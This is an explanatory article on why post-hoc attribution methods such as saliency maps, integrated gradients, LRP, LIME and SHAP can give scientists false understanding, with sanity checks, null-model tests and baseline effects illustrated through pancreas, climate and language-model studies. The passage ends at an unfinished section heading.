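# False understanding from post-hoc explanations in scientific machine learning, and how to guard against it

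## What post-hoc explanations are and what scientists ask of them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model makes its predictions, produced by a separate method after training. Researchers use these methods because a deep neural network holds its rules in a very large number of fitted weights, and nobody can read a reason from them. The most common product is an attribution map, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a gene, a grid cell on a weather map) a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. The scores make a saliency map when drawn over an image. The field is called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of it serves engineers who want to check a model before they rely on it. Scientists now also use it to learn about whatever the model predicts, and *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*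 (Oh and Jin, 2026) collects examples from neuroscience, physics, economics and many other fields.

Type 2 diabetes leaves only subtle traces in the pancreas, and a pathologist looking at a slice of the organ under the microscope cannot say with much certainty whether the donor had the disease. In *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*, Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026) looked for traces that people had missed. They took tissue from 100 living donors who were having pancreatic surgery at two German hospitals, 35 of them with type 2 diabetes, and stained thin sections to show particular structures, including hormone-producing cells, fat cells and nerve fibres. They trained neural networks on 75 donors to tell diabetic from non-diabetic tissue and tested them on the other 25. The best set of networks reached an AUROC of 0.956, which is a good score, but on few people.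 (AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diabetic donor above a randomly chosen non-diabetic one; guessing gives 0.5.)

The prediction itself has no medical use, since doctors diagnose diabetes from blood. The team wanted to know what the networks based the prediction on. They computed maps of the patches and pixels that had driven the networks' outputs, and these maps repeatedly highlighted islets (the clusters of hormone-producing cells), fat cells, connective tissue and nerve fibres. Then they measured several of these structures directly. In a regression that also included age, sex, body mass index and chronic pancreatitis, diabetes was associated with more connective tissue and with islets closer to fat cells. Klein and colleagues propose on this basis that fat cells in the pancreas, together with its nerve supply, play a central role in the disease.

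They acknowledge that the maps show where the important regions are but not why they are important, which is why they took the measurements. The measurements give mixed support. The regression used 600 images from 100 donors but had no term for which donor an image came from, so its p-values are probably smaller than they should be. When the team ran the analysis on their fluorescence images, none of the tissue measures was significantly associated with diabetes status, though this analysis had less statistical power. Still, the score of 0.956 came from fluorescence images, so the best networks may well have relied on something that nobody has measured yet.

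### How the methods work

Write $h(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_M$. The plainest attribution method is the gradient,

$$s_i(x) = \frac{\partial h(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ alone changes a little. It is cheap, and it describes the slope at a single point, which can mislead. Suppose the output climbs one for one with the amount of a stain, levels off once the amount reaches 1, and the image at hand has an amount of 2. The gradient is zero, though without the stain the output would have been zero as well.

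Integrated gradients, which Klein and colleagues used, fix this problem. The user picks a baseline, a reference input that stands for "nothing here". The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance. In the example, with a baseline of zero, the average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the stain gets a score of 1, which is the whole output. The scores depend on the choice of baseline. Klein and colleagues chose a black pixel, so a pixel that is already black scores exactly zero, however the network uses it, because its distance from the baseline is zero. They also ran a variant that averages over many baseline images.

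Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), popular in climate science, also works backwards through the network, but it divides up the output value itself. LRP gives each unit one layer down a share according to what it contributed, then splits those shares the same way at each earlier layer until every input feature has one. The input features' shares add up to the output.

All of these methods need access to the inside of the network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image, and makes many copies with random pieces missing. It runs the model on every copy, then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. This linear model is called the surrogate, and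 its coefficients are the explanation. The surrogate only needs to match the original model on inputs close to the one being explained. Even there, the choice of pieces limits what it can explain. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let $N$ be the set of all $M$ features and $v(S)$ the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

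$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

Feature $i$'s score is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. Suppose a model has two features, and its expected output is 10 when neither is known, 14 with only the first, 12 with only the second and 20 with both. The first feature adds 4 if it is revealed first and 8 if it is revealed last, so its score is 6. The second adds 2 or 6, so its score is 4. Together, the scores account for the increase from 10 to 20.

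Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only this one meets three conditions: the scores sum to the model's output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof is sound, but people tend to conclude more from it than it establishes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that it holds for a given $v$, which somebody still has to choose.

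That choice is about how to fill in the unknown features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two methods. Interventional Shapley values fill them in with values drawn without regard to the known features, while observational ones use values that usually occur with the known features. The paper tests both on a linear model fitted to survey data on 25,535 people. The model predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but does not use body mass index. Body mass index received no credit under the interventional method but some under the observational one, because it correlates with features the model used.

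A counterfactual explanation is a copy of the input with a small change, found by search, that flips the model's decision. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that an income above 3,000 dollars would have brought approval. For a chest X-ray, the counterfactual might be the same image with one shadow removed.

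Concept methods try to explain a network's output in terms more useful to a biologist than pixels. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the user gathers images that show a concept, such as fibrosis, and others that do not. A simple classifier finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets. The gradient of the output along that direction measures whether more of the concept raises the output.

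The last type of post-hoc explanation is a written justification. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a common design in which an extra component learns to write explanations from human-written examples. The component gets good at producing what a person would say about the case, but nothing in the procedure ties its words to what the model computed.

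### From the phenomenon to the reader's belief

Oh and Jin write the arrangement as a chain. At one end is the phenomenon $f$, the true relation between, say, the state of a pancreas and diabetes. The model $h$ approximates $f$ through training. The explanation $g$ approximates $h$, and some method computes it from $h$. (Lundberg and Lee, like Ribeiro and colleagues, use the letter $f$ for the model.) Their chain stops there, but nobody learns anything until a person reads $g$ and forms a belief $b$, so it needs one more link:

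$$f \leftarrow h \leftarrow g \leftarrow b.$$

Reliability describes the link between model and phenomenon, or how well the predictions of $h$ match outcomes in the world. The AUROC of 0.956 measures this.

Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation $g$ describes what the model $h$ computes. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that separates faithfulness from giving a correct argument for the answer. If a model uses a silly rule, a faithful explanation will describe that silly rule. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out and will misdescribe the model on some inputs. The practical question is whether it is faithful enough for its intended use.

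Plausibility is how convincing $g$ looks to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as independent of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful. For example, a saliency map of the pancreas that highlights the islets is plausible to a diabetes researcher even before anyone has checked the network.

People often confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with a thought experiment. A system highlights words in a text to explain a model's answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task, because they would trust the sensible-looking explanations and distrust the odd ones. Yet every highlight is random, and none of them describes the model's computation. So neither users'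 approval nor their improved performance is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness tests should exclude human judgement altogether, because a person who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would not need the explanation.

A Shapley value is a number, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) observes that no standard procedure exists for turning it into a statement about the model's behaviour. Data scientists have to interpret it themselves, and two of them can form different beliefs from the same correct number.

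### Understanding the model, and understanding nature with it

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Debugging is the older use of explanations, and it worked very well here. The developers already knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, so they needed only an accurate description of the model $h$.

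Scientists like Klein and colleagues want to use the interpretation itself as a scientific result. Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019) explicitly proposed this use in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, noting that earth scientists had mostly used interpretation to check that a network was right for the right reasons. In *Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network*, Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to temperature. They trained a small network on climate simulations to identify the decade of a world temperature map, then used LRP to see which regions it relied on. They argue that those regions are reliable indicators of forced change, meaning change caused by outside influences such as greenhouse gases rather than the climate's own fluctuations.

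Oh and Jin, following the philosopher Emily Sullivan, call the debugger's goal understanding *of* the model and the scientist's goal understanding *with* the model. The scientist's goal is more demanding because it also involves $f$. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) notes that a phrase like "this feature is important" can describe either the model or the process that generated the data, and that in practice it is often unclear which one the speaker means. Martens and colleagues express the distinction as two questions a loan applicant might ask: why the system refused credit, and why the applicant is not creditworthy. The first can be answered from the bank's model alone.

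The right explanation can even depend on the aim. For loan decisions, Chen and colleagues found that interventional Shapley values were far better at identifying features that, when adjusted, lowered the model's predicted risk of default. For biology, they took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 because they spread credit over correlated genes, whereas the fitted model had kept only some from each group. This helps researchers choose which genes to test, but it doesn't show which gene in a correlated group affects the response, and outside a simulation the correct genes aren't known in advance.

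Claims about nature also differ in how much evidence they need. The claim "These regions are reliable indicators of the decade" is about prediction, and a faithful map of an accurate network largely supports it, at least for the simulated climates on which the network trained. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect reliability and faithfulness cannot establish a claim about mechanism, such as "Fat cells near the islets contribute to diabetes."

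Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, divides the labour differently. XAI identifies the "what", the data on which the model relied, and human scientists work out the "why". If the "what" agrees with existing knowledge, it can reassure experts that the results are trustworthy; if it disagrees, there may be something to discover. This is a sensible description of how people work with the maps, but it assumes, as Mengaldo openly states, that the model has learned something real about the phenomenon and that the explanation captures it. Both assumptions are in doubt. Agreement with existing knowledge shows only that the explanation is plausible, since a map can match what the expert already believed for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.

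### Understanding and the sense of it

In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) are enthusiastic about using these methods in science, but they warn that post-hoc justifications, especially those that imitate human reasoning, can create "a false sense of understanding". Psychologists have shown that people can feel they understand why something happens when they don't, so a reader's confidence is a poor guide to whether an explanation has worked.

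We can judge understanding better by what a person can do after seeing an explanation. Martens and colleagues draw on an old idea from cognitive psychology, that understanding something means having a working mental model of it. Someone who understands $h$ should be able to predict its output on a new input, say how the output will respond if a given feature changes, and say on what kind of input the explanation would stop holding. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test of the first ability called forward simulation, in which people see an input and its explanation and have to say what the model decided. Someone who understands $f$ should have the same abilities, but the predictions are about new patients or new storms and the changes are experiments on the world. Vinuesa and colleagues also appeal to intervention and success under new conditions when they say what an explanation in science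 is for.

Oh and Jin use the philosophers' term "objectual understanding" for a weaker kind of understanding, a grasp of how the items in a domain are related, perhaps only statistically, without knowledge of what produces the pattern. The pancreas study provides this kind of understanding. It also identifies one limit of its account, since the link that Klein and colleagues found between the area of fat-cell clusters and insulin secretion weakens as body mass index rises. But nobody can yet tell from the maps what would happen to a patient's islets if the fat cells around them were gone. Klein and colleagues write that the molecular mechanism by which islets and fat cells affect each other remains poorly understood.

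## Attribution maps that look right on untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained a network to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays, using images from a Radiological Society of North America competition. They drew a saliency map for one of the X-rays with a method called guided backpropagation. When they replaced all the network's weights with random numbers and drew the map again, it looked the same.

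A network with random weights cannot estimate anyone's age, so its attribution map can't explain how the trained network does. Most readers would still accept the map, just as they would accept a map of the pancreas that highlights the islets. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two general tests, neither of which requires knowing the correct explanation.

### Removing what the network has learned

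The parameter randomisation test starts with a trained network and an attribution map for one image. The researcher resets the layer nearest the output to random weights and computes the map again for the same image. They then reset the next layer down as well and repeat the process until no trained weights are left. In a variant, the researcher resets only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. If the attribution method depends on what the network has learned, its map should change a great deal. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on a large network trained on the ImageNet photographs, resetting it in 17 blocks, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

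The data randomisation test instead trains a fresh network on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 may now count as a 7, until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled training set right. Large networks can do this by memorising, but they do no better than guessing on new images. The researcher then compares the network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps could not have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

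Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the maps agree when their pixels are ranked by score, using either the signed scores or their absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch and comes closer to how a person would judge their similarity.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer, passed both tests because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but deletes negative values each time the gradient passes back through a unit. This gives cleaner maps, but the method failed because they stayed the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, also failed. With shuffled labels, the guided maps changed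 somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer.

For integrated gradients, and for the simpler product of gradient and input, the result depended on the measure. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks had been randomised, and the unsigned measures also showed that the maps remained similar. But the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The weights therefore determined whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, while the photograph largely determined which pixels had large scores. Many people display only the size of the scores, which discards the sign, the part that depended most clearly on the network.

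### Why an edge map pleases the eye

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with the saliency maps and found that the maps from guided backpropagation and its relatives resembled it most. Edges outline objects, and readers already know which object is in the picture, so when they see a bird's outline highlighted, they can easily conclude that the network found the bird.

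A network with a single layer shows how edges can appear without any learning. Slide a filter $w$ of three by three weights over the image $x$, set negative responses to zero and add up the rest. Write $a_{ij}$ for a switch that is 1 where the response is positive and 0 where it isn't. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}.$$

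In a flat region of the image, the filter responds equally everywhere, so the nine switches are either all on or all off. Every pixel there gets the same gradient, which is the sum of the nine weights if the switches are on and zero if they are off. Near an edge, some switches are on and others off, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels. This happens with almost any random $w$. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in deep networks, but their experiments are consistent with it.

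Methods that multiply the gradient by the input can also produce a map that resembles the input even when the gradient is only noise, because the product is a noisy copy of the image in which black areas stay at zero. This applies to integrated gradients with a black baseline, as in the pancreas study, and to a basic version of LRP, which in some networks is equivalent to gradient times input.

### Disputes over the tests

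Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a method fail the sanity check. In an image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to respond to. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too. A good method should then produce similar maps for the two networks.

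They treat this as confounding. The task determines both which images the researcher looks at and what the trained network has learned, so a comparison on one task mixes up the effect of the network with the effect of the task. Their corrected comparison averages over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x),$$

where $S(x;M)$ is the map for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one.

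They then built tasks in which a trained network should rely on an unusual part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the damaged ones. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. Guided backpropagation now passed. Its map for the trained network covered only the espresso, while its map for a random network covered both pictures.

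This shows that guided backpropagation's maps depend on the network to some extent. It's less reassuring for someone with an ordinary dataset, because a method can do well on the corrected comparison by responding to the network on a single artificial task. On the X-rays, you still couldn't tell from the guided backpropagation map whether the network was trained or random. Yona and Greenfeld worry that the corrected test is too easy to pass to help much in choosing between methods.

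Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, go after the measurements. They point to later work in which integrated gradients pass once the scores keep their signs, though Adebayo and colleagues had already plotted the signed correlation and reported its collapse. Their objection to SSIM is more serious. SSIM is a product of two factors. One compares the average scores in two patches $A$ and $B$, and the other compares their patterns:

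$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and this factor almost vanishes, which makes the whole product tiny. A low SSIM counts as a pass, so a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent mark. The original paper's appendix contains an example of this, offered for a different purpose: over 50 images, the average SSIM between a gradient map and random noise was 0.00027. Gradient maps of deep networks look rather like noise to begin with, so it is hard to know how much of the gradient's good result came from its dependence on the weights.

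Binder and colleagues also show that randomising a network from the top layer down removes less of what it has learned than it seems to. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the intact lower layers, it can't affect the network's output, so a faithful map should give it a score of zero both before and after the randomisation. They kept the lower part of an image network, up to layer 12, and randomised the rest five times. The LRP maps still didn't highlight lake water and grass. In networks with skip connections, which carry activity around a layer unchanged, randomising one layer left the outputs strongly correlated with the original ones.

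The argument explains why maps stay similar partway through the procedure. It doesn't explain the X-ray, where no trained layer remained.

Binder and colleagues started from two results that seem to conflict. Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly under randomisation, yet they clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients at finding regions that lower the network's output when blurred. This may be because, in ordinary photographs, the network usually does use the outlined object. A method that always outlines the object would then be right most of the time, even if its maps depended little on the network. But it would fail when the network relies on something unexpected, which is when a scientist most needs it.

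Results also vary between replications. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to randomizing the weights, though it measured similarity on only ten examples.

Neither Yona and Greenfeld nor Binder and colleagues defend a method that ignores the network. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation should not be used to rank methods or as the sole reason to choose or discard one, which seems right. But a researcher who only wants to know whether one striking map from one network would have been just as striking without training can still find out by redrawing it with random weights.

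### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists had met a similar problem years earlier. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional content. The researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many. A brain scan contains thousands of measured points, and if each is tested separately with a 5% false alarm rate, about one in twenty will look significant even when there is no brain activity.

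*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with random weights. It feeds the network 300 sentences from film reviews and looks for correlations between the network's internal activity and whether each review was positive. Many combinations of layer and direction of activity correlate with sentiment at $p<0.05$. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the sentiment from the activity, also does better than chance.

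The paper calls this the easy case, because a correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because even random weights give each word its own vector. The average over a sentence therefore retains some trace of its words, and words like "dreadful" predict a bad review. So the probe can decode sentiment from the activity even though the network hasn't learned anything about sentiment.

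The paper's appendix measures how much this matters for trained networks by comparing each with 100 randomised copies. For sentiment, using 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, using 500 sentences, only the middle layers stood out from the random copies, and by much less than from guessing.

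A third experiment concerns the claim that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activity as it read their names. They kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the model's input) and randomised the layers above. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, so they accounted for about 45% of the variation in position. After the random layers, the figure was still about 0.38. By the end of the network, the trained layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, so the model does learn something about geography beyond its embeddings. But the embeddings alone beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations, so anyone comparing the trained layers only with guessing would have credited them with geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

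*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names four ways for an explanation to fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result changes with the random seed or the sample of data, or the analyst has skipped a correction.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as a straight line fits a circle badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The paper considers this the deepest problem of the four, and a comparison with random networks does not solve it.
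- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** a probe measures whether sentiment is readable from the activity, and the author reports that the network computes it.

The film-review example combines estimation error with mismatch. Ordinary statistics deals with the former, and a null model deals with much of the latter.

### Readable features from random weights

A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that represents the activity of the network being studied as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, called a latent, corresponds to one concept. Unlike TCAV, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to supply the concepts in advance. Since a dictionary may have tens of thousands of latents, researchers often use a language model to label them. They give the model passages in which a latent is active, and it writes a description. Researchers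 then give a model passages with certain words marked, and it uses the description to predict which marks are correct. If its predictions are accurate, the latent counts as interpretable.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. In a control, they gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

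The control suggests that a latent can score well just by responding to one word. A word still produces a consistent pattern of activity in a random network, so the description "responds to this word" can be perfectly accurate there. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different words. The spread grows in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the latents there represent something more abstract, but it stays low in random models. So the trained models did contain something extra that the standard score missed. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

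The overlap isn't universal. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably worse than trained ones, and earlier work on chess-playing networks found much better features in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that random networks do unusually well on language because its concepts are already sparse, with most words absent from most sentences.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and randomised the explanation tool. They trained sparse autoencoders with parts of the dictionary fixed at, or held close to, random starting values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. In the version that matched full training on interpretability, each dictionary vector could move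 until its cosine similarity with its random start fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a learned component of 0.6 perpendicular to that start. This baseline could therefore learn a good deal, which makes the result a little less damaging to sparse autoencoders than the scores suggest. Even so, scores that barely change under such a restriction are weak evidence that the dictionary contains the model's own concepts.

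### Running the test on a scientific claim

Suppose a team reports that 40% of the attribution in its pancreas maps falls on islets. To test this, the team creates $K$ null models, for example networks of the same design with random weights, and puts each one through the whole pipeline: the same images, attribution method, smoothing, threshold and overlap calculation. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of null models scoring at least as high}}{K+1}.$$

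The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be one of $K+1$ equivalent draws, and its chance of ranking first would be $1/(K+1)$. The lowest possible value is therefore $1/20=0.05$ with $K=19$ and 0.01 with $K=99$. With $K=19$, a single null model that reaches 40% would raise the value from 0.05 to 0.10.

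Searching across layers quickly weakens this evidence. A team that tests 12 layers separately and applies a Bonferroni correction needs $p\le 0.05/12$ for any one of them, which requires at least 239 null models. The team can instead make the search part of the pipeline by comparing the trained network's best layer with each null model's own best layer. Nineteen null models are then enough again.

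*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating which null model a study used, because each null model preserves different things and so tests something different.

| Null model | What it preserves | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The network's design and the inputs | Does the finding require any training? |
| Random layers above trained embeddings | What the embeddings have learned | Do the later layers add anything? |
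| Network trained on shuffled labels | The design, the inputs and the training procedure | Does the finding depend on how inputs relate to labels? |
| One block reset | Everything learned elsewhere | Does the finding depend on what this block learned? |
| Randomly rotated representation | Distances and angles between patterns of activity | Are the individual units special, or would any axes do? |

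For the islets, random weights would show whether the 40% merely reflects bright staining and the shape of the tissue. Networks trained on shuffled diagnoses would test the medical claim more directly, since they have learned to process the same images but nothing general about diabetes. They also take more computation, because the team has to train every one of them, whereas a rotation or a reset block needs at most one pass through the network.

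Some combinations of control and explanation are useless. Rotating the activity doesn't test an ordinary linear probe, because the probe fits the rotated activity just as well as the original. Rotation is meant for testing claims that a particular unit detects a particular thing. Shuffling only the probe's labels, without retraining the network, tests only whether the probe beats guessing, and a probe on the random BERT would pass that test too.

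The size of the difference matters as much as the p-value. With enough null models, a trained network that puts 40% of its attribution on islets will stand out from random ones that put 38% there, even though training explains little of why the map looks right. The team should also train its own network more than once, because null models don't show how much trained networks differ from one another. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that even high-level findings can change with the random seed, and that sparse autoencoders that start from different random values can learn different features.

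### Sensitive to training, but not necessarily correct

Researchers still use the 2018 test, and some read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises an image classifier, finds that the new maps have little in common with the old ones, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That doesn't follow, because a map can depend on the network's weights without explaining what the network does. Suppose a method fed the weights into a random number generator and painted the result over the image. Changing one weight would change the whole map, so the method would pass the test easily, but its maps would explain nothing.

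The p-value test would catch that method, because its maps would cover the islets no better for a trained network than for a random one. But a low p-value shows only that training raised the score. The plain gradient passed both original tests, yet it can give a zero score to a stain that the whole output depends on.

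## One prediction, several incompatible explanations

The gradient gives that stain a score of 0, and integrated gradients give it a score of 1. Both are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of adding a little more stain, while integrated gradients measure the effect of the stain compared with having none. The same disagreement occurs in models simple enough to understand without an explanation.

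The function $h(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ computes the area of a rectangle from its width $x_1$ and height $x_2$. For a rectangle 2 wide and 3 high, the output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2). A small increase in width adds more area than the same increase in height, so width looks like the more important feature.

To compute Shapley values, we replace each unknown feature with its value in a baseline rectangle, say one that measures 1 by 1. Revealing the width first raises the area from 1 to 2, and revealing it last raises the area from 3 to 6. The width's score is the average of these increases, 1 and 3, which is 2. For the height, the increases are 2 and 4, so its score is 3, and height now looks more important than width.

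| Explanation of the area at (2, 3) | Width | Height | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley values, baseline (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Shapley values, baseline (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The model is the same in every row, but changing the baseline can reverse the ranking. Integrated gradients would give the same scores as Shapley values for all four baselines, because for this model both methods give the width a score of $(x_1-b_1)(x_2+b_2)/2$, where $(b_1,b_2)$ is the baseline.

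### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline determines what the rectangle is compared with. The baseline (2, 0) has the same width as the rectangle being explained, so width can't account for any of the difference in area, and all 6 units are attributed to height.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that we cannot drop the baseline and have the scores add up to the output itself. If a model outputs 5 for every input, none of its features affects the output, so every score should be zero, but the scores would also have to add up to 5.

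Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed how much the choice of baseline matters for a climate network. Using 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model, they trained a small network to take a map of one year's temperatures from one simulation and predict that year's global mean temperature averaged over all 80. Averaging removes most natural fluctuations, so the network had to pick out the forced warming and ignore events like El Niño. Its average error on ten held-out simulations was about 0.07 °C.

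They then explained one prediction, 15.4 °C for the year 2022 in one simulation, using four baselines. The first was a map of zeros, for which the network predicts about 0 °C. The scores therefore had to add up to 15.4 °C, and most of the credit went to the area between 55° south and 55° north. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network had learned how heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet warm. This conclusion seems too strong, because the warm tropics would also get most of the credit if the network only averaged the map.

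With the same simulation's average for 1850–1880 as the baseline, the scores added up to only 1.3 °C. They highlighted the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the northern Pacific. The high latitudes scored close to zero despite warming strongly, perhaps because their temperatures fluctuate too much to be a reliable guide. With 2025 as the baseline, the scores added up to −0.3 °C and fell mostly on the northern Pacific and Southern Ocean. With 2070–2100, they added up to −2.6 °C, and most of the globe had negative scores.

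So the importance of the Himalayas to the prediction depends on what 2022 is compared with. They mattered a lot for distinguishing 2022 from the nineteenth century, but little for distinguishing it from a planet at 0 °C.

The team produced every map with both integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks. The two methods gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline, though Mamalakis and colleagues think this is because the network is simple and the task nearly linear. Anyone comparing the methods with different baselines would have found a large disagreement and might have attributed it to the methods rather than the baselines.

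This mistake is easy to make because some methods have a built-in baseline. Gradient times input and the usual forms of LRP use zero. The meaning of zero depends on how the researchers prepared the data. If they subtracted each variable's mean, zero is the average state. Otherwise, it may be a state that never occurs.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared seven explanation methods on a network that forecasts the Lorenz system, a set of three equations whose solutions trace a shape like a butterfly's wings. The switches from one wing to the other are hard to predict. Near the middle of the shape, a tiny change in the variables $x$ or $y$ can determine which wing comes next, so the gradient is largest there. But $x$ and $y$ are close to zero there, so gradient times input assigns them almost no importance.

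The signed scores from the gradient were almost uncorrelated with those from gradient times input and LRP (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02). Integrated gradients and Shapley values formed a third group. Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could also calculate, without using the network, what each kind of method should give, and these answers fell into the same three groups. Two explanations of one forecast can therefore be unrelated without either being wrong.

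Mamalakis and colleagues think that classifiers require less choice of baseline, since the classes already provide the comparison. One baseline is enough if it contains no information about the class. Klein and colleagues' black pixels seem a natural candidate, and a team can check by running its network on an entirely black image. If the black image scored 0.90 for diabetes and the real tissue scored 0.95, the map would explain only the 0.05 difference.

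### A theorem about local behaviour

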